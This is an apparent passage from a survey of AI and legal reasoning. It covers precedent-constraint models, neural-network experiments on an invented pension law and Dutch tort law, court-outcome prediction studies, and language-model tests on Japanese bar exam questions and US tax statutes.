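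In Gardner's salt story, the buyer relies on the traditional rule to call the seller's reply a counter-offer, and the seller relies on the Uniform Commercial Code to call it an acceptance. Neither argument contains a mistake, so the program needs a reason to prefer one. Lawyers have three standard principles for choosing: a specific law prevails over a general one, a higher law over a lower one, and a later law over an earlier one. All three favor the seller, because the code applies only to certain contracts, is a statute, and came later. But the buyer can attack a premise, for example by arguing that the reply was not definite enough for the code to apply. The seller must have an answer to every attack to win.

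The principles can conflict, as when a new general statute contradicts an old specific one. Prakken and Sartor allowed several orderings, and Hage let the parties argue about priority as they would about anything else. Thomas Gordon had meanwhile modelled legal pleading as a game with rules for the moves each side may make. These systems show how a dispute should proceed and which argument currently stands, but Bench-Capon doubted that logic alone could supply the preferences. "All birds fly" and "all mammals bear live young" have the same form, but a reader must know how many birds are flightless to see that the first is much weaker.

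In 1998 Prakken and Sartor applied their method to precedents by turning each case into three rules. Under the first, the plaintiff's factors are a reason for the plaintiff to win. Under the second, the defendant's factors are a reason for the defendant to win. The third uses the past decision to rank the winner's reason above the loser's, which supplies the preference that the logic lacked.

### When a precedent forces the result

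The philosopher John Horty asked when precedents leave a court no choice. In his result model, the side that won a precedent must also win a new case if it has at least the same factors in its favor and its opponent has no new ones, because the new case is then at least as strong for that side. In symbols, if *W* and *L* are the winner's and loser's factors in the precedent, and *W′* and *L′* are the same two sides' factors in the new case, the condition is *W* ⊆ *W′* and *L′* ⊆ *L*, where ⊆ means "is contained in".

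Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* gives a small example with two invented precedents and a new case.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception precedent | defendant deceived plaintiff; security measures | information obtainable elsewhere; secret disclosed | Plaintiff |
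| Bribery precedent | defendant bribed an employee | information obtainable elsewhere; secret disclosed | Defendant |
| New case | defendant bribed an employee; security measures | product can be reverse-engineered; secret disclosed | Open |

Neither precedent forces a result in the new case, so the court may decide either way. The plaintiff won the deception case, but the new case involved no deception, and competitors could work out the secret by taking the product apart, a new factor that favors the defendant. The defendant won the bribery case, but the information there was available elsewhere, whereas in the new case it was not and the plaintiff had also taken security measures.

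In a changed version of the case, the defendant deceived the plaintiff and also bribed an employee, the plaintiff took security measures, and the only factor favoring the defendant is that the plaintiff disclosed the secret. The plaintiff must win, because both of the plaintiff's factors from the deception precedent are present and disclosure was already among the defendant's factors there.

The result model ignores the reasons the earlier court gave, but Horty's reason model takes them into account. Suppose the court in the deception precedent had relied on the deception alone. Under the reason model, a later plaintiff who was deceived but took no security measures would have to win if the defendant had no new factors, whereas the result model would leave the court free to decide either way. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty (2015) concluded that courts are best seen as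 building up a ranking of reasons, which later courts must keep consistent.

A later court can weaken this constraint by reinterpreting the precedent. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, points out that judges sometimes treat as essential a fact that the earlier court never relied on. In the example, a judge might decide that the security measures were essential to the earlier decision. Mullins shows that if judges may always do this, the reason model collapses into the result model, and a court's stated reasons no longer bind anyone. Mullins defends the reason model by treating such reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling.

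Real precedents may also contradict one another. In an example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), one defendant wins with fewer favorable factors and more unfavorable ones than another defendant who lost. The two decisions can then require opposite outcomes in a later case. The result model can detect the conflict, but a court needs other information to resolve it, such as the rank of the courts or the dates of the decisions.

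The larger problem is that precedents leave many comparisons unsettled. With 13 factors on each side, there are 8,192 possible combinations for the plaintiff and as many for the defendant, or more than 67 million pairs to compare. One precedent can settle many pairs at once, but Bench-Capon thinks that settling them all would probably take more cases than courts have ever decided. Adding the broader factors from CATO's hierarchy to the model does not simply fill the gap, because Ilaria Canavotto and Horty found that it forces some results that were open before and opens others that were forced. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon concludes that these factors should help to explain a result but not determine it.

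### The purposes of the law

Donald Berman and Carole Hafner had already objected in 1993 that factors leave out the purposes of the law. They illustrated this with three cases, about a fox hunter, a duck hunter and a fisherman. In a HYPO-style argument, the fisherman's rival cites the fox case, and the fisherman replies with the duck case. The rival answers that the duck hunter owned the pond, whereas nobody owned the sea, and that he himself was a competitor, not a malicious neighbor. Bench-Capon writes that the reasoning then "runs out".

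The list of factors may also be incomplete. None of Berman and Hafner's factors favored the fox hunter, yet one judge dissented because he thought that hunting foxes was useful to society and that the law should encourage it. The factors covered the features of the dispute but not the social value of hunting, which was the point on which the judges disagreed.

Berman and Hafner also criticized HYPO for ignoring the date, place and court rank of its precedents, which dated from 1845 to 1980 and came from different states. In HYPO's defense, Bench-Capon argues that it was meant to model one part of legal argument, and that law teachers also discuss cases without regard to such context. That defense is fair, but a practicing lawyer could not safely rely on a program that ignored whether a precedent was binding.

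Bench-Capon and Sartor answered the point about purposes by attaching a social value to each factor. Deciding for the side a factor favors promotes that factor's value. Past outcomes therefore reveal a ranking of values as well as of factors, and the value ranking can settle combinations of factors that no court has considered. Suppose a fur trader has almost caught a fox on open land when a passer-by kills it for fun and takes it home. The duck hunter's win does not force a win for the trader, because the duck hunter also owned his land. But the opinion in the duck case shows that the judges valued encouraging trade above having a clear rule of possession. The trader wins under that ranking, and the program can give the reason.

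The ranking in this example rests on one English decision of 1707, and a court in another place or century might rank the same values differently. A person must also decide which value each factor serves. Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon tried to reduce this manual work with AGATHA, a program that searches for the theory of factors and values that best explains a set of decisions. Its best version was right in 30 of 32 trade-secret cases, close to IBP's rate. The test was small because most of the cases IBP's developers had analysed were not available to other researchers. With so few cases, one more error would have lowered AGATHA's accuracy by three percentage points.

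### Turning opinions into factors

All these programs relied on a person to read each opinion first and list its features. This work takes time and legal knowledge, which is one reason the collection grew only from 33 cases to about 185 in some twenty years. Like Gardner's translation of the telegrams, it also involves legal judgment, since whoever marks "security measures" as present has decided that the plaintiff's precautions were more than minimal.

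The list of relevant features also changes over time. American police may search a car without a warrant if they have good reason and might lose the evidence by waiting. When the Supreme Court created this exception in 1925, in *Carroll v. United States*, it did not mention privacy. By 1976, in *South Dakota v. Opperman*, the Court was stressing the driver's expectation of privacy. In 1985, in *California v. Carney*, the justices had to consider what distinguishes a vehicle from a home on wheels. A program with factors drawn up in 1930 could not have represented the arguments in *Carney*, while one using today's factors describes the 1925 case in terms its judges did not use.

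Brüninghaus and Ashley tried to automate the reading with SMILE, a program that learned to find CATO's factors in short written summaries of cases. It replaced names with roles, so that "Kawneer" became "defendant", and looked for patterns of who did what to whom. In *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (2009), they passed SMILE's factors to IBP to predict the winner. SMILE was much weaker than people at finding factors, and the two programs together scored close to 70 per cent, about 20 points below IBP's score when people supplied the factors. That difference comes from the reading alone, a task on which researchers have since tested language models.

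## Neural networks and the prediction of court decisions, 1990–2021

The programs that argued from precedent relied on people to read each opinion and list its features. Neural networks seemed to make that work unnecessary. Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, explained that networks are attractive because their builders do not have to get every rule from a specialist and repeat the work whenever the law changes. Aikenhead added that specialists who weigh many considerations often reach a conclusion first and fit rules to it afterwards, so even a careful interview may not reveal how they reason.

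Networks of that period had an input layer, with one number for each feature of a case, an output layer that gave the answer, and usually one or more hidden layers between them. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes on a single number. A network without hidden layers can only add up points for and against a claim, so it cannot represent a feature that helps one claimant and harms another. Hidden layers remove that limit, but a network still gives only one output for each input. If two training cases have the same features and opposite outcomes, its output is a compromise between them, whereas a court would ask which decision was right.

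### An invented pension benefit

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested whether a network could classify legal cases correctly and whether anyone could justify its answers by examining it. He used an invented law, because in a real and poorly understood area nobody could have judged the network's reasons. The benefit helped pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

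1. The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
2. The claimant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

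Twelve facts determine whether a claimant qualifies. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant numbers to each case, for a total of 64 inputs, to test whether they would cause errors. He then used a program to generate 2,400 training cases, in half of which the claimant qualified. The other 1,200 cases fell into six groups of 200, each designed to fail a particular condition, with the remaining facts chosen at random.

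Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers and tested them on 2,000 new cases generated in the same way as the training cases. The networks scored 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent respectively, and he thought this accuracy might be good enough even for a legal application.

He then tested how the networks used age by constructing claimants who met the other five conditions and varying their age from 0 to 100. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and at 65 for men. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at almost every age, so they would have paid a pensioners' benefit to children. The network with three hidden layers took some account of age and sex, but its thresholds were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. None of the networks took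 account of the distance condition.

### How four conditions give 99 per cent

The networks could ignore two conditions because a claimant who failed one of them had usually failed another as well. Bench-Capon assumed that a fact chosen at random fails its condition about half the time. A network that checked only whether the claimant was the patient's spouse would reject the 200 claimants designed to fail that condition. It would also reject about half of the other 1,000 non-qualifying claimants, who happened not to be spouses either, for a total of about 700 out of 1,200.

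A network that checks four of the six conditions rejects the 800 claimants that the program designed to fail one of those four. The program designed the other 400 to fail one of the two ignored conditions. The first check rejects about 200 of these by chance, the second 100, the third 50 and the fourth 25, which leaves about 25 wrongly accepted. In general, a network that checks *k* of the six conditions wrongly accepts about 200(6 − *k*)/2ᵏ claimants and correctly accepts all 1,200 who qualify.

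| Conditions checked | Non-qualifying claimants rejected (of 1,200) | Wrongly accepted | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 25 | 99.0% |

The networks achieved almost exactly the last figure. To check the explanation, Bench-Capon built a test in which every non-qualifying claimant failed only one condition, so the networks could not reject a claimant correctly because of a different failed condition. The scores fell to 72.25, 76.67 and 74.33 per cent. If half the claimants in that test qualified, as in the training cases, a network that had fully learned four conditions and ignored two would have scored about 83 per cent. The networks had therefore probably learned even those four conditions imperfectly.

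### Better training cases

Bench-Capon next trained the networks on 1,200 qualifying claimants and 1,200 who each failed exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never scored much above 80 per cent. The other two now scored about 98 per cent on the difficult test, and their outputs followed the conditions more closely. They reproduced the five-year difference between the qualifying ages for men and women, but wrongly set those ages at 50 and 45. They also treated distance in opposite ways for in-patients and out-patients, as the conditions required, but switched at 40 miles instead of 50.

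On the original test, however, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25 per cent both before and after retraining. That score alone could not distinguish the network that ignored age from the one that used it. Bench-Capon could tell them apart and prepare the better training cases because he had written the law himself. He thought real claims might resemble the better set, since people with no chance of a benefit seldom apply, but he warned against relying on that in an area nobody understands beforehand.

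He also tried to extract rules from a network by giving it the outcome and reading off the typical inputs. This method ranked marriage to the patient and absence from the country as most important, which was encouraging. But it ranked two of the irrelevant inputs above sex, and it gave distance little weight because the effect of distance depends on the type of patient. Someone who already suspected that sex and age work together could test the idea on the network, but would have had difficulty discovering it that way.

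Dan Hunter, a legal scholar who also worked on legal computing, later praised the method but objected that such an experiment is not really about law, because the cases came from fixed rules. Bench-Capon had conceded that his conditions were not open-textured, and reported much the same results when he blurred them. Hunter's objection is fair with regard to open texture, but the experiment revealed a failure that would be harder to detect in real law, where nobody has the complete rule to compare with the network.

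Split-Up, an Australian program of the 1990s, proposed how to divide a divorcing couple's property. Australian family law lists factors for judges to consider, such as each spouse's contributions and future needs, but does not fix how much each factor counts. Andrew Stranieri, John Zeleznikow and their colleagues broke the decision into smaller questions, using rules for some and neural networks trained on past judgments for others. A lawyer could therefore see which intermediate findings led to the proposed division, but not how a network had weighed the factors behind a particular finding.

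### The replication and Dutch tort law

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the pension experiment with modern software. They trained each network 50 times and averaged the results. They also tested the age and distance conditions separately, using claimants who satisfied every other condition. On the distance test, half the claimants qualified, so a network that ignored distance would score 50 per cent.

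The table gives their results, in per cent, for networks with one hidden layer. "Ordinary" training cases are those in which a claimant who does not qualify may fail several conditions.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | One-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 with single failures | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
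| 50,000 with single failures | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

More data helped only a little unless the cases were well chosen. Training on about twenty times as many ordinary cases raised the score on the age test from 52 to 60 per cent, while training on 2,400 better-chosen cases raised it to 86. The better-chosen cases lowered the score on the ordinary test by three points, so a developer who compared only ordinary scores would have picked the network that had learned the age rule less well. With 50,000 single-failure cases, networks with three hidden layers finally switched their answers at the correct ages, 60 and 65.

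Steging and colleagues also used a real law, two articles of the Dutch civil code. Under these articles, a person must repair damage if the person's act caused it, the act was unlawful, and the act is attributable, or "imputable", to that person. If the act broke a statute, the statute must also have been meant to prevent that kind of damage. An act is imputable if it was the person's fault, or if a legal provision or common opinion makes the person responsible for it. Ten yes-or-no facts describe each case, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them.

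Networks trained on every possible case were almost perfect, but anyone who had all the cases could look up the answer. Networks trained on 500 cases, about a third of the possibilities, scored between 98 and 99 per cent on an ordinary test. The researchers then tested the networks on imputability alone. Any one of three grounds makes an act imputable, so seven of the eight combinations do, and a network that always answered "yes" would score 87.5 per cent. The networks scored between 91 and 94 per cent. For acts that were not imputable, the correct output was 0, but the network with three hidden layers gave an average of 0.875. Following its output would have made people pay for damage that Dutch law does not attribute to them.

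The researchers drew from this a procedure for testing any learned model. Developers first measure the model's ordinary accuracy. If that is high enough, they ask an expert to design test cases that each isolate one part of the law, and check whether the model gets them right. This is similar to how programmers test each part of a program separately, and it would have caught the false rule that wild mushrooms are not property. But it checks only the conditions the expert thinks of, and an open-textured word such as "dishonestly" has no complete list of conditions to test.

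### Predicting real courts

By the 2010s courts had put enough judgments online for researchers to train programs on their text. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) tried to predict whether that court had found a violation of the prohibition of torture, the right to a fair trial, or the right to private and family life. Half of their 584 cases had a violation, so a random guess would be right 50 per cent of the time. They used a support vector machine, a simpler method than a neural network, which finds the weights for phrases that best separate the two outcomes.

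The program counted common phrases of up to four words and grouped phrases that appeared in similar contexts into topics. Its best version used these topics together with the court's account of the facts, and was right in 79 per cent of cases on average. It was right in 76 per cent using the factual account alone, and in only 62 per cent using the section on legal arguments alone. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for the legal realists' view that judges respond mainly to facts in hard cases. The comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledged, because 360 of the 584 cases had no section on legal arguments.

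Some of the topics matched known case law. For example, the program associated long prison sentences with no violation, and a state's failure to enforce its own courts' judgments with a violation. But one list of words pointing towards an unfair trial, as Bench-Capon later noted, included "court", "applicant", "January" and "September", and no lawyer could use such a list as an argument.

Researchers have coded US Supreme Court cases by hand back to the eighteenth century. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse in 28,009 cases from 1816 to 2015. They used a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and averages their predictions, and they predicted each term using only data from earlier terms. The model correctly predicted 70.2 per cent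 of case outcomes and 71.9 per cent of justices' votes. Always guessing "affirm" would have been right in about 60 per cent of the cases. Over the last century, the model beat a simple baseline tuned with hindsight by nearly 5 per cent.

The model used facts such as which court the case came from, how often each justice had voted to reverse, how far the justice's record was politically from the lower court's decision, and how long the Supreme Court was taking to decide. It did not use legal arguments. Its inputs are reasonable grounds for a prediction, but a justice could not cite them in an opinion.

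*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) introduced neural networks to the prediction of English-language human rights cases. The researchers collected about 11,500 cases, trained and tuned their models on those up to 2013, and tested them on 2,998 from 2014 to 2018. About 66 per cent of the test cases involved a violation, so a program that always predicted one would be right that often without having learned anything. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For each outcome, this score combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of actual cases that it found, and then averages the results for the two outcomes. The program that always predicts a violation scores only 39.7 out of 100, because it never finds a case without one.

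A support vector machine that counted phrases scored 71.8, and the best neural network scored 82.0. That network was built on BERT, a language model that could read only 512 word fragments at a time, while a typical case ran to about 2,500 words. BERT on its own read only the opening of each case and scored lower than a coin toss. The best network read each fact separately and then combined the results.

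Predicting which article of the convention a state had violated was much harder. The best network scored 60.0 overall on a related F1 measure, but only 8.9 on articles with fewer than 50 training cases. Replacing names of people and places with general labels lowered its violation score from 82.0 to 80.1, which suggests that it had relied on them slightly. Chalkidis and colleagues examined which words a similar network gave weight to in a case in which police had beaten a man for hours. The words included "concussion" and "bruises", but also "Kharkiv", the city where it happened. They concluded that such weights were far from justifications that lawyers could trust.

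### Facts written with the decision

Medvedeva and Mcbride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7 per cent actually predicted court decisions. Most of the others used information that became available only with the decision. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) explains that this sometimes included the verdict itself, and reports that accuracy is much lower in the few papers that do predict decisions.

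Even when researchers delete the verdict, the "facts" they give a prediction program usually come from the judgment. Judges apply the law to the facts they find from the evidence, and *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that they usually settle those facts only when they reach their judgment. If a court believes that police beat a prisoner, it will write that they beat him; if not, it may write that he alleged a beating and that no doctor recorded an injury. Either account gives the program much of the answer. The factor-based prediction programs had the same weakness.

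Aletras and colleagues had acknowledged this problem. They used the judgments in place of the original applications, which they could not access. They gave reasons to think that the human rights court's accounts of the facts were less slanted than they might be. The court seldom investigates facts itself and relies on national courts that have already heard the case. It also has to appear impartial, and the parties usually accept the facts and argue about their legal significance. These are good reasons for a court that reviews other courts' work, but they apply much less to a trial court, where the dispute is often entirely about the facts.

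These prediction studies do not address the objection that nearly all applications to the European Court of Human Rights fail before reaching judgment. In 2015 the court rejected about 83,700 applications at a preliminary stage and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Its published database omits the rejected applications, so a model trained on the judgments has learned nothing from them and could badly mislead a person deciding whether to apply.

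*Legal Fact Prediction* proposes that programs should first use the evidence to predict which facts the judge will find. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, instead predicted outcomes directly from the documents that parties and courts had filed before each case ended. They took 102,721 American civil cases, trained a model on the earlier ones and tested it on the latest fifth. At each filing, the model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right for 61 per cent of documents, compared with 45 per cent for always guessing "settlement". When it put the chance of a win above 90 per cent, it was right 97 per cent of the time, and equally confident predictions of a loss were right 95 per cent of the time, but it was that confident for only about one document in twenty.

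The model's most useful information was the outcomes of similar earlier cases, which its designers compare to a lawyer's reasoning by analogy. Adding this and other details to the basic data raised accuracy only from 58 to 61 per cent. The gain came almost entirely from cases that were already fairly predictable.

Lera and colleagues call a case hard when the model spreads its probabilities evenly over the three outcomes. This differs from asking whether competent lawyers could seriously disagree about the case. A debt claim may be easy to predict because the debtor will not appear in court, even if the law is doubtful. Another case may be hard to predict because the parties know something that is not in the file, though any lawyer who knew it would be certain. The researchers accept that their data cannot separate these explanations.

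### When the law changes

In 2020 Bench-Capon returned to machine learning and law with a more general argument. A program trained on past cases looks for what they have in common, but a judge deciding a new case may lay down a rule that none of them contains. The new rule has to fit those cases, and judges also mean it to govern later ones. The rule that best summarizes past cases may therefore be wrong for the next one.

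A network trained on English theft cases decided under the *Ghosh* test of dishonesty would have learned a defence that the Supreme Court removed in 2017, and the earlier outcomes gave no sign of the change. Decisions can also be wrong when they are made. Bench-Capon cited Dutch experiments that suggested an error rate above 20 per cent in routine welfare decisions, and a program trained on such decisions would learn to repeat the errors.

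Some evidence supports him. When another group of researchers working on the human rights court mixed cases from different years, they averaged 77 per cent accuracy on the three rights that Aletras and colleagues had studied. When they trained only on older cases and tested on newer ones, their average accuracy was between 58 and 68 per cent. It was lowest after a ten-year gap, though they also had fewer training cases for that test. The group also predicted outcomes across nine rights with 65 per cent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone.

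One reply is that developers can keep retraining their programs, as Katz and colleagues did before each Supreme Court term. Accuracy also need not fall much over time. The model built by Chalkidis and colleagues scored 82.0 on cases decided after all those in its training data, although the facts it was given still came from the judgments. A forecast that is right four times in five can also help a client decide whether to settle, even though nobody would accept a judge who was wrong one time in five.

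Hand-written rules are also based on past law, and their writers did not foresee the new test for dishonesty either. But they could have deleted the old requirement from an expert system on the day of the judgment. A network would need retraining on enough new cases, and until then it would keep making mistakes about the defendants the change affected.

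## Language models answer legal questions, 2018–2023

The programs that predicted court decisions each learned one task from one collection of cases. From about 2018, researchers instead started with language models pretrained on a vast amount of ordinary text. During pretraining, a network learns to guess hidden or upcoming words, and so picks up vocabulary, grammar and a good deal of general knowledge. A developer then either fine-tunes the network, by continuing its training on examples of one task, or writes a prompt, a text that states the task and stops where the answer should begin. Google's BERT (2018) needed fine-tuning, but OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was large enough that a prompt alone often worked.

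With language models, users no longer had to list factors or encode facts. Gardner had needed at least nine nested statements to encode six words of a telegram, whereas a lawyer could now paste the whole telegram into a prompt. Pretrained models could also, in principle, keep up with changes in the law, because a user could put a new statute into the prompt on the day it took effect, without retraining the network on new cases. This works only if the model's answer depends on the statute in the prompt, and in the first careful tests it did not.

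Researchers mostly used two kinds of test. In question answering, the model receives a question and has to supply the law itself. In entailment, it receives a legal text and a statement, and has to decide whether the statement follows. For example, given the section of the Theft Act on wild mushrooms, the model should reject the statement that Ann stole the wild mushrooms she picked for her supper. Without the section, the problem also tests whether the model knows the rule.

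### Japanese bar exam questions

The Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE), which began in 2014, uses yes-or-no questions from the civil law part of the Japanese bar exam. In its entailment task, the organisers normally supply the articles of the Civil Code that settle each question. *Task 4* (Kano, 2024), a presentation by one of the organisers, gives an example based on Article 572. Under this article, an agreement to exclude the warranty does not protect a seller who concealed a fact he knew or who created a right in the property for somebody else. The exam statement is that parties may exclude the warranty, but the seller stays liable for rights he established for a third party, and the correct answer is yes. For example, a man who leases his house to a cousin and then sells it without warranty is still liable to the buyer for the lease.

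A program could get this question right by noticing that the statement closely follows the article's wording. In other questions, the connection is less obvious. One concerns a nineteen-year-old who promises a gift and then revokes the promise without the consent of the person with parental authority. The relevant article uses the term "statutory agent", and a reader has to know that a parent can be one. *Overview of Japanese Statute Law Retrieval and Entailment Task at COLIEE-2018* (Yoshioka, Kano and colleagues, 2018) reports that no team's best search program ranked that article among its first ten results.

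| Year | Questions | Best official score | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 69 | 63.8% | Hand-made rules for conditions, exceptions and negation |
| 2021 | 81 | 70.4% | Several BERT models combined |
| 2022 | 109 | 67.9% | BERT models combined with hand-made rules |
| 2023 | 101 | 78.2% | A general language model with prompts |
| 2026 | 82 | 96.3% | Nine language models combined |

From 2018 to 2021, a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored between 51 and 53 per cent. The task was harder in 2018 because teams also had to find the articles themselves. A separate contest in 2021 also withheld the articles, and Rabelo et al. (2021) report that GPT-3 scored 43.2 per cent in it, less than a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored. Even programs that were given the articles that year handled negation badly. None scored more than 68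 per cent on the 28 questions that involved it, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 79 per cent.

Some exams are also easier than others. The program that won in 2023 scored 78 per cent on that year's exam, 80 per cent on the 2020 exam and 65 per cent on the 2019 exam. A rise of a few points from one year to the next therefore means little, though the 96 per cent scored in 2026 is well above all three of those scores.

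Goebel, Kano and colleagues (2023), in *Summary of the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2023*, worried that companies might have trained their models on questions and answers much like the exam's, since outsiders did not know what text the companies had used. The organisers left GPT-4 out of the official ranking because nobody could reproduce its results. One team's three GPT-4 entries scored between 75 and 78 per cent, no better than the official winner. By 2026 the competition's rules allowed only open models released before a cutoff date (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026, *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*).

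### SARA: nine sections of tax law

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), a dataset for testing whether a program can apply a law it has just received. SARA uses nine sections of the US tax code, which set income tax rates, define marriage and dependants, grant exemptions and deductions, and tax employers. The researchers cut provisions for special groups such as sailors and made sure the sections referred only to each other.

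The resulting provisions are still intricate. One sets the tax of an unmarried person whose taxable income is between $22,100 and $53,500 at $3,315 plus 28 per cent of the excess over $22,100. On $30,000 that comes to $5,527. But a reader has to use other sections to calculate taxable income, subtracting amounts that depend on marriage, age and dependants. Under another provision, two earlier paragraphs apply with $750 in place of $600 if the person is neither married nor a surviving spouse.

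For each subsection, the researchers wrote two short cases, one where it applies and one where it does not, and a law professor checked them. In one case, Alice and Bob marry in April 2012 and legally separate under a divorce decree in September 2017. The question is whether section 7703(a)(2), which treats separated people as unmarried, applies to Alice for 2012. It does not, because the separation came five years later. A program that only found a divorce in both the section and the case would get this wrong. SARA has 276 cases of this kind. Another 100 ask how much tax somebody owes, which may require applying all nine sections.

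SARA contains only easy questions because its simplified sections leave little open texture, such as the ambiguity that once led the Supreme Court to rule on whether tomatoes were "vegetables" under a customs law.

### The Prolog solver

Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the nine sections into Prolog, much as the Imperial College group had done with the nationality statute. Each subsection became one rule. They then translated every case by hand, using 61 basic relations for things that the statutes leave undefined, such as marriages and payments. In simplified form, the sentence "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" became:

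```
marriage(m1)
party(m1, Alice)
party(m1, Bob)
start(m1, 24 January 1993)
```

A question about a subsection became a query that Prolog could prove or fail to prove, and a question about tax became a query for the unknown amount. The rules also had to include common knowledge that the tax code leaves unstated, such as the fact that a marriage ends when either spouse dies.

The solver answered all 376 cases correctly. This shows that the nine sections determine every answer once somebody has read the law and the facts correctly, but the researchers had done that reading themselves. They noted that experts must write such a solver, that a program would have to translate new cases into its notation, and that a small mistake can ruin the result.

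### Neural models that ignored the law

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 176 of the yes-or-no cases and tested it on the other 100. BERT received the relevant subsection, the facts and the question. It scored 49 per cent, or 53 per cent when training also adjusted its top layer. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Without the subsection, BERT scored 55 per cent. These differences are well within the margin of error, so BERT's answers did not measurably depend on the law. The training set-up was sound, since BERT reached 73.6 per cent on ordinary entailment problems with no legal content.

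They also continued BERT's pretraining on a large collection of American court decisions to produce Legal BERT, which was much better than the original at predicting hidden words in legal text. It also picked out terms defined in a leading law dictionary better than two trained lawyers did, although the lawyers did not know the dictionary's criteria and read only a few passages. On SARA, Legal BERT scored between 48 and 49 per cent, so its familiarity with legal language had not helped it apply a rule.

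For the tax questions, an answer counted as correct if it was within $5,000 or 10 per cent of the true amount, whichever was larger. A baseline that always answered $11,023 was correct in four of the 20 test cases, and the best trained model was correct in five.

### GPT-3 and the tax code

Holzenberger and colleagues had predicted that a larger language model, applied in the ordinary way, would not do better. Three years later, the same researchers tested GPT-3 on the 100 yes-or-no test cases in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023). They tried ten approaches, varying whether the prompt included the statute, worked examples, or the instruction "Let's think step by step". They left out the tax amounts because GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic with large numbers.

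The scores ranged from 38 to 71 per cent. The best prompt contained the statute and the case, with no examples and no instruction to reason step by step. It beat the previous best of 59 per cent, set by a BERT-based program that relied on some manually added structure. The margin probably slightly overstates the improvement, because all ten prompts were compared on the same 100 cases.

GPT-3 used the statute in its prompt at least sometimes. With no worked examples, adding the statute raised the score from 38 to 71 per cent. With ten worked examples, it scored 57 per cent whether or not the prompt included the statute. Telling it to go step by step raised the score from 48 to 60 per cent in one set-up and lowered it from 71 to 65 per cent in another.

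Some errors came at the last step. In one case, Alice marries Bob's father, Charlie, and the question is whether she is related to Bob under paragraph (C), which covers parents and their ancestors. Step-parents come under paragraph (D). GPT-3 correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother but then concluded that paragraph (C) applied.

GPT-3 also made errors in recalling statutes. When the prompt contained no statute, it sometimes supplied the text itself, with the wrong wording and attributed to the wrong paragraph. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore tested how much of the United States Code, the collection of federal statutes, GPT-3 had memorised. They showed it the text of ten sections from each of the code's 53 titles, without the section numbers. It named the right title for 63 per cent of the sections but the exact section for only 13 per cent. When asked for a section by number,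 it never reproduced one exactly, and its text was hardly closer to the right section than to others in the same title. But it correctly identified eight of SARA's nine sections from their text, presumably because people write about them so often. Its 71 per cent accuracy on SARA could therefore be partly due to text about tax in its training data.

### Invented statutes

To rule out memory, the researchers wrote a program that generated statutes full of made-up words. One of them amounts to this:

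```
(a) A rolang is a soultratessly or a parkinse.
(b) A soultratessly is an oxideney or a chastiles.
(c) A parkinse is a portle or a frestes.
```

GPT-3 was asked whether subsection (b) applied to Alexis, a portle. The correct answer was no, because portles appear only in (c). GPT-3's output restated all three definitions correctly but then concluded that (b) applied.

GPT-3 was right 78 per cent of the time on statutes of this size, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its score fell to between 66 and 77 per cent as the statutes gained more terms or more layers of definition. In nearly all its mistakes, GPT-3 applied a provision that did not apply. Rewriting the subsections as plain numbered sentences made almost no difference overall, so the statutory layout was not the cause.

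GPT-3's score depended heavily on how the question was worded. It scored 77 per cent when asked "Is section 1001(b) applicable to Alexis?" but 52 per cent when asked whether Alexis was a rolang "as per" that section. Two worked examples in the prompt raised its score on the simplest statutes to 100 per cent, so it could evidently follow two definitions in a row, and many of its earlier errors may have come from misreading the question. On the largest statutes tested, which were still far simpler than most of the tax code, the examples raised its score only from 75 to 81 per cent.

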